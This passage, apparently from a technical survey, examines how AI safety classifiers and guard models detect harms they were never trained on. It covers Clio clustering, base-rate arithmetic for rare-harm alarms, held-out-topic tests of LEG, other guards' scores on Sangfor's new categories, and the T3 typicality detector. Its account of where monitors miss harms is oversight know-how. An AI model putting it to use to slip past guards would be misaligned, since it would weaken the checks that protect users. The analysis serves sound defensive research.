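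Clio may be more useful for finding what a guard misses in categories it already has. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the researchers found missed harms, including translations of sexually explicit text, and false alarms, including requests for help with résumés. A developer could make the same comparison before and after adding a category. If a group's concern rating held steady while its flag rate fell, that would suggest forgetting, even if no test set covered the group. People would have to check the conversations, because the ratings also come from a language model.

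### How later use of Clio bears on rare harms

Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to its announcement, *Clio* (2024). That year it ran studies for Stanford, Oxford and METR on about 250,000 conversations each. The studies were about how people use Claude, but some of the results revealed violations of Anthropic's rules.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. The descriptions tend to exaggerate because the instructions to Claude favour catching harms over avoiding false alarms. Claude will find a problem in every conversation if researchers ask it to name one in each. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups, and a small topic can be grouped with unrelated ones.

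Privacy protection limits the search further. Clio deletes small groups of conversations, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from Clio, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future research studies. Its safety team doesn't apply these minimums, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

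Besides clustering, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public information as sources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that internal investigations found several weapons projects. In a related case, a buyer in Russia used Claude for price requests and supplier searches to obtain goods with military uses. Each of these requests looked mundane, but the buyer also used Claude, from the same account, to write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls.

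### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Rare harms are difficult to find even with a good detector. Suppose a service handles one million conversations a day, and ten of them involve a harm that nobody has defined. A novelty score flags nearly all of the ten, along with 1% of everything else. If a share $\pi$ of conversations involve the new harm, and the score has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

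$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}\approx\frac{0.00001}{0.00001+0.01}\approx 0.001$$

The score produces about 10,000 alarms a day, and about one in a thousand is real. The table shows how both numbers change with the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (AdaptiveGuard on ordinary prompts) | 35,000 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
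| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

AdaptiveGuard reached 96.8% precision on a test where more than half the prompts were disguised attacks. If only one prompt in 100 were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 22%. False positives matter more for AdaptiveGuard than for a system with reviewers, because Yang and colleagues describe no step for checking whether a flagged prompt is harmful. If the system treated every flagged conversation as unsafe and had a 1% false positive rate, about 999 of every 1,000 updates in the example would train the guard on a wrong label.

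The score reduces the number of inputs people need to review, but not enough to make the work manageable by itself. Reviewing all 10,000 alarms at one minute each would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

Another model could check the alarms before reviewers do. If a language model forwarded nine of the ten harmful conversations and 5% of the harmless ones, reviewers would receive about 509 a day, and about one in 57 would be harmful. The share of harmless conversations forwarded may be higher than 5%, because Claude tends to find problems in ordinary conversations. The model would also have to recognize a harm that no policy describes.

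Clustering reduces the work by letting reviewers judge many conversations together. If each cluster must contain at least 30 conversations, 10,000 alarms can form at most 333 clusters, which would take under six hours to check at a minute each. But waiting for a cluster to form delays detection. At ten conversations a day, the new harm would take at least three days to reach 30, and longer if the score missed some of them or the clustering split them up. Sampling would lengthen the delay, because a run on 250,000 conversations, the size of Anthropic's research studies, would contain only two or three examples of the new harm.

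With a smaller minimum cluster size, reviewers would see the harm sooner but would also have to check more clusters of noise. Developers can't rely on clusters to catch requests that could lead to severe harm, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, because the harm may happen before a cluster forms. They can also start an update from one credible customer report, like the bank's report about gambling, without waiting for a cluster.

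## What guard models do with harms they were never trained on

Finding a new harm in live traffic can take days or longer. Until then, users depend on how the guard already handles such requests. It may block some of them because they resemble harms it was trained on. For example, a guard trained to block fraud might also block a request for help rigging a poker game, even if its policy never mentions gambling. Researchers can measure this by removing a known harm from the training data and then testing the guard on it.

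### Removing four topics from the training data

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, ran this test on a guard called LEG. LEG labels each prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words that justify the label. The version they used has 86 million parameters and starts from DeBERTa-v3, a language model pretrained on general text.

WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, sorts its harmful prompts into topics. Islam and Surdeanu picked four topics at random, removed every training example from those topics and trained LEG on the rest. They compared this model with a LEG model trained on all the examples. The table gives the F1 of each model's verdicts, in percent, and the recall that this F1 implies if each topic's test set contains only harmful prompts.

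| Topic | F1, topic included | F1, topic removed | Recall, topic included | Recall, topic removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77 | 45 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82 | 80 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98 | 98 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97 | 100 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learns general signs of unsafe behaviour rather than memorizing each topic's vocabulary, and so generalizes robustly to unseen categories. They call the copyright score reasonable for an unseen topic, but the implied recall means LEG missed more than half of the copyright requests, compared with less than a quarter when it had trained on them.

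The paper doesn't report how often the retrained guard flagged harmless prompts. A guard that flagged more of everything would also do well on this test, although removing harmful examples from the training data should make a guard flag less.

Other results in the paper show that LEG relies heavily on individual words. When the researchers hid the three words that LEG rated most unsafe in each prompt, its F1 fell from 87.1 to 77.0 on WildGuardMix and from 83.6 to 46.9 on AEGIS2.0. LEG also takes context into account, since it flagged only 5.6% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest. But words like "steal" and "kill" occur in many kinds of harmful request, so a guard that has learned them from some topics can use them to detect harm in others.

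LEG's training also emphasizes such words. If a word appears $c_s$ times in safe contexts and $c_u$ times in unsafe ones, its weight is approximately

$$\delta=\frac{|c_s-c_u|}{c_s+c_u}$$

A word with 90 unsafe uses and 10 safe ones has a weight $\delta$ of 0.8, and a word with 50 of each has a weight of zero. If the guard mislabels a word that has its usual meaning, the loss for that word is multiplied by up to $1+\delta$, which is 1.8 for the first word.

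Copyright requests probably contain fewer of these words, because asking for the full text of a novel sounds much like asking for a summary. Even with copyright examples in its training data, LEG had an F1 of 47.7 at marking the words that made those requests unsafe, compared with 68 to 77 for the other three topics.

### How new the removed topics were

For three of the four removed topics, similar topics stayed in the training data. Islam and Surdeanu removed disinformation but kept a separate topic for misinformation that causes material harm. They also kept cyberattacks and private information, which overlap with fraud, and hate speech, which can include threats of violence. No remaining topic was as close to copyright. The results therefore fit the idea that a guard model catches a new harm if it resembles one it was trained on, though four topics are too few to establish this.

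Some examples of the removed harms may also have stayed in the training data under other labels, and the paper describes no check for this. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), a study of refusals by chat models, did check for such overlap. To train on harassment and test on chemical and biological weapons, the study used Claude and Gemini to search 700 harassment prompts for any mention of such weapons, and removed the two prompts they found.

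*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also removed overlapping examples, using a language model and then a manual check. It reports that chat models produce different types of harm through a shared mechanism. If language models also detect different harms through a shared mechanism, that could help a guard generalize between topics, but producing and detecting harmful text may depend on different parts of a model.

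The four topics were not new to DeBERTa-v3 either. Its pretraining text would have included plenty about violence and fraud, so LEG only had to learn that such content counts as unsafe. A drug or scam that appears after pretraining would be harder to recognize, and a test that removes old topics can't measure how much harder.

### Changing the source as well as the topic

LEG's accuracy fell more when it was trained on a different dataset than when three of the four topics were removed from its training data. Trained on AEGIS2.0, it scored an F1 of 75.6 on WildGuardMix, compared with 86.9 after training on WildGuardMix itself. The two datasets differ in writing style and labelling rules as well as topics. A new harm in live traffic will often differ from the training data in several of these ways, so the results for removed topics probably overstate how well LEG would detect it.

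Other researchers test guards on whole datasets that they left out of training. *RSafe* (2025) uses WildGuard's test set to represent emerging harms, although many of the set's categories are familiar. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers for malicious prompts by leaving one dataset out of training at a time. It also tests two existing detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for an AI system. ProtectAI's detector caught none of the plainly harmful requests and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, so its high recall is weak evidence of generalization.

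Probes, which read a chat model's internal vectors, have similar problems. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that they performed much worse on unfamiliar data. It also found that malicious prompts rewritten to be harmless, but with the same structure, still produced vectors close to those of the originals. This suggests that the probes had learned the form of the prompts more than their meaning. Tsatsos found that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and that a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another.

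*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harm and reported high accuracy for each. Each probe had only ten harmful prompts and ten safe ones, split between training and testing. High accuracy on a probe's own category also doesn't show whether it would detect the other 54. Testing every probe on every category would show which harms are similar enough that training on one helps detect another.

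### Other companies' guards on Sangfor's new categories

Ming and colleagues tested other developers' guards on the three categories that were new to Sangfor's guard. The table gives F1 scores in percent. The last row shows the score a guard would get by flagging every conversation, calculated from the sizes of the test sets.

| Guard | Territorial claims | Physical-harm misinformation | Gambling |
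|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 21.24 | 55.37 | 63.23 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.88 | 66.67 | 28.78 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.10 | 63.83 | 8.58 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.60 | 88.79 | 84.24 |
| Sangfor's original guard | 21.56 | 60.96 | 52.42 |
| Flagging everything | 69 | 82 | 64 |

ShieldGemma's score on territorial claims implies that it caught one of 2,034 harmful conversations. Llama Guard 3 caught between 9 and 17, depending on how many false alarms it raised.

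Ming and colleagues attribute part of the gap to language, because Llama Guard and ShieldGemma mainly use English templates and the test sets mix Chinese and English. But language can't explain Qwen3Guard's result, because the model scored 95.59 on the Chinese-language CHiSafetyBench and 93.39 on Sangfor's classical Chinese attacks. Llama Guard also beat Qwen3Guard on physical-harm misinformation.

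Differences in policy probably matter more. Ming and colleagues ran each guard with its official prompt template and don't mention adding the new categories to any template. YuFeng-XGuard can apply new rules from its prompt, but they don't seem to have given it any. Llama Guard 3's policy has no category for false territorial claims, so answering "safe" was correct under Meta's rules. The policy's specialized advice category covers responses that present dangerous activities as safe, which may be why the model did better on physical harm. A researcher could add a definition of the new harm to the prompt and rerun the test to see whether a guard still misses the harm when its policy covers it.

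Sangfor's original guard is a clearer example of a blind spot. Its policy already listed violations of territorial sovereignty under national security, but its training examples had not covered claims like these. The guard scored only 21.56, so listing the harm in the policy was not enough for the guard to detect it.

These results seem to conflict with LEG's, since LEG caught about 98% of disinformation prompts without training on that topic. The results probably differ because a request to write a fake news story makes its purpose obvious, while Sangfor's examples simply state something false. One example says to turn on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, and its harmless counterpart says to open the windows. Telling them apart requires knowing that switching on a fan can ignite the gas. Resemblance to known harms doesn't help, because the two versions resemble each other more than either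 resembles a known harm.

Qwen3Guard's F1 on physical harm rose from 33.76 with 0.6 billion parameters to 55.37 with 8 billion, but its F1 on territorial claims fell from 27.05 to 21.24. Larger guards may do better on physical harm because they have learned more facts. But a guard can learn that Chongqing is in China without learning to block claims that it isn't.

Sangfor built the test sets largely from its own guard's mistakes, so guards trained on similar public data might do better on an ordinary sample of these harms.

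*Poly-Guard* found large differences in how well guards handle the same specialized harms. It tested 19 guards on rules from particular fields, such as those against insider trading or forged evidence. The 3-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian scored an F1 of 90.4 on finance and 80.2 on law, while ShieldGemma-9B scored 1.9 and 2.8.

Newer versions of Llama Guard sometimes did worse. On violations of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, recall fell from 60.2% for Llama Guard 2 to 24.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 3.4% for Llama Guard 4, although all three have a privacy category. Over the same versions, F1 on the rules of messaging platforms rose from 49.7 to 62.1. Meta changed the base model each time, so the new categories may not have caused the drop. Still, a guard can improve on common harms while missing more violations of a kind its developer may never have tested.

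### Modelling acceptable traffic instead

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, propose a detector that never trains on harmful examples. Their system, T3, learns what harmless text looks like and flags anything that differs:

1. The developer collects about 40,000 harmless prompts from public datasets such as Alpaca.
2. Three embedding models, including the BGE-M3 model that Sangfor uses, convert each prompt into a vector.
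3. For each new text, the system takes four measurements per embedding model of how the text's vector lies relative to the harmless ones.
4. A statistical model, fitted only to harmless text, flags unusual combinations of measurements.

One of these measurements is density. The system draws a ball around each of $m$ harmless vectors, just large enough to contain its $k$ nearest harmless neighbours. It then counts how many balls contain the new vector $y$:

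$$\text{density}(y)=\frac{1}{km}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[y\in\text{ball}_i\big]$$

With 1,000 harmless prompts and $k=5$, a text inside five balls has a density of 5/5,000 = 0.001, which is the expected value for harmless text. A text outside every ball has a density of zero.

Some evidence supports modelling harmless prompts rather than harmful ones. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) fitted a detector to harmful prompts and found that new harmful prompts looked less typical of that group than ordinary prompts did. Harmful prompts apparently vary too much to form a single compact cluster.

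The table shows the share of harmless texts that T3 flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones, and the lowest share for any other method in the same comparison. The first three tests use online comments, and the rest use requests to an AI system.

| Test | T3 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 14.1% |
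| AdvBench | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| WildGuardMix | 36.6% | 59.9% |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails | 87.6% | 72.7% |

Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 reduced false positives 37-fold on OffensEval, but they compare it with a guard that flagged 75.2% of harmless texts. The best alternative, Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, flagged 51.7% on the same test, so T3's advantage over it was about 26-fold. T3 did much worse on HarmBench and BeaverTails, whose requests are closer to what a guard for an AI system has to classify.

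T3's strongest results may come largely from differences between datasets. The harmful texts came from each benchmark, but the harmless ones came from T3's own collection of instructions. On OffensEval, T3 could score well by distinguishing tweets from instructions, and it might flag harmless tweets just as readily. Its false positive rate on *Poly-Guard*'s human resources rules was 0.4%, but Ganguly and colleagues again used their own harmless prompts instead of the matched ones in the benchmark. Their claim that T3 works in more than 14 languages has the same weakness, because a detector trained on English might also flag harmless Japanese text.

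The evaluation of T3 on WildGuardMix counted any prompt written in an adversarial style as harmful, even if the dataset labelled it harmless. T3 therefore got credit for flagging unusual wording, whether or not the request was dangerous.

T3 did no better than guessing when harmful and harmless texts came from the same source. On hh-rlhf, a dataset of paired answers in which people preferred one to the other, every method Ganguly and colleagues tried had an AUC of about 0.5. This test was too harsh, since people can reject an answer that isn't harmful. On OR-Bench, which tests harmless requests that seem dangerous, T3 had a false positive rate of 25.2%, compared with 14.8% for the smallest Llama Guard 3.

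T3 may also do worse on rare harms, because two of its four measurements depend on the other messages it receives. It draws a ball around each new message, just large enough to reach its nearest neighbours among the incoming messages, then checks which harmless prompts from the training data fall inside. Suppose a harmful message is at distance 0.2 from others of its kind and 1 from ordinary text. If many similar messages arrive together, the ball has a radius of about 0.2 and contains no harmless prompts, so the message looks unusual. If it arrives alone among ordinary messages, the radius is about 1 and the ball may contain some harmless prompts, so the message looks more normal. In a separate set of tests, removing these two measurements raised T3's false positive rate from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%.

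A developer could add a new harm to T3 by deleting examples of it from the harmless collection and refitting the system, without collecting any harmful examples. If the collection contains requests for betting advice, for instance, T3 treats them as typical, much as a guard trained on outdated "safe" labels does. Deleting them and refitting should be quick, because T3 reached an AUC of about 90% with only 1,000 harmless prompts. But it might change little, because betting questions could still lie close to harmless questions about probability.

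### "Other" and "needs caution"

A developer can also give annotators a label for content that fits no category. The original Aegis dataset (Ghosh et al., 2024) had two such labels. Annotators used "Other" for harms outside the list and "Needs Caution" for content they could not clearly call safe or unsafe.

NVIDIA trained two guards on this dataset. Aegis Permissive treats "Needs Caution" as safe, and Aegis Defensive treats it as unsafe. *Poly-Guard* tested both, with these results in percent:

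| Rules | Recall, Permissive | Recall, Defensive | F1, Permissive | F1, Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 32.0 | 60.9 | 48.2 | 75.4 |
| Law | 15.5 | 36.2 | 25.9 | 52.1 |
| Education | 29.9 | 55.1 | 41.5 | 67.6 |
| GDPR | 45.7 | 81.6 | 55.3 | 75.9 |

Treating doubtful content as unsafe roughly doubled recall on finance, law and education. In finance, precision calculated from the scores was about 98% for both guards, so the extra detections added few false alarms. The guard probably detected signs of harm in many violations of specialized rules even though its policy did not name them.

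An "other" category seems to help less. LEG trained on the one in WildGuardMix but scored an F1 of 79.8 on it, the second lowest of 14 topics, which implies a recall of about 66%. Harms in such a category have little in common, so learning some of them may not help a model recognize others. Li and colleagues' image classifier had the same problem, because its extra class covered only things that resembled the examples.

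Neither label is likely to help with a harm that looks ordinary to annotators, such as the question about hot pot in Chongqing. But a developer can send "Needs Caution" messages to reviewers instead of blocking them all. Reviewers may find harms that deserve their own categories, as Ghosh and colleagues did with "Other".
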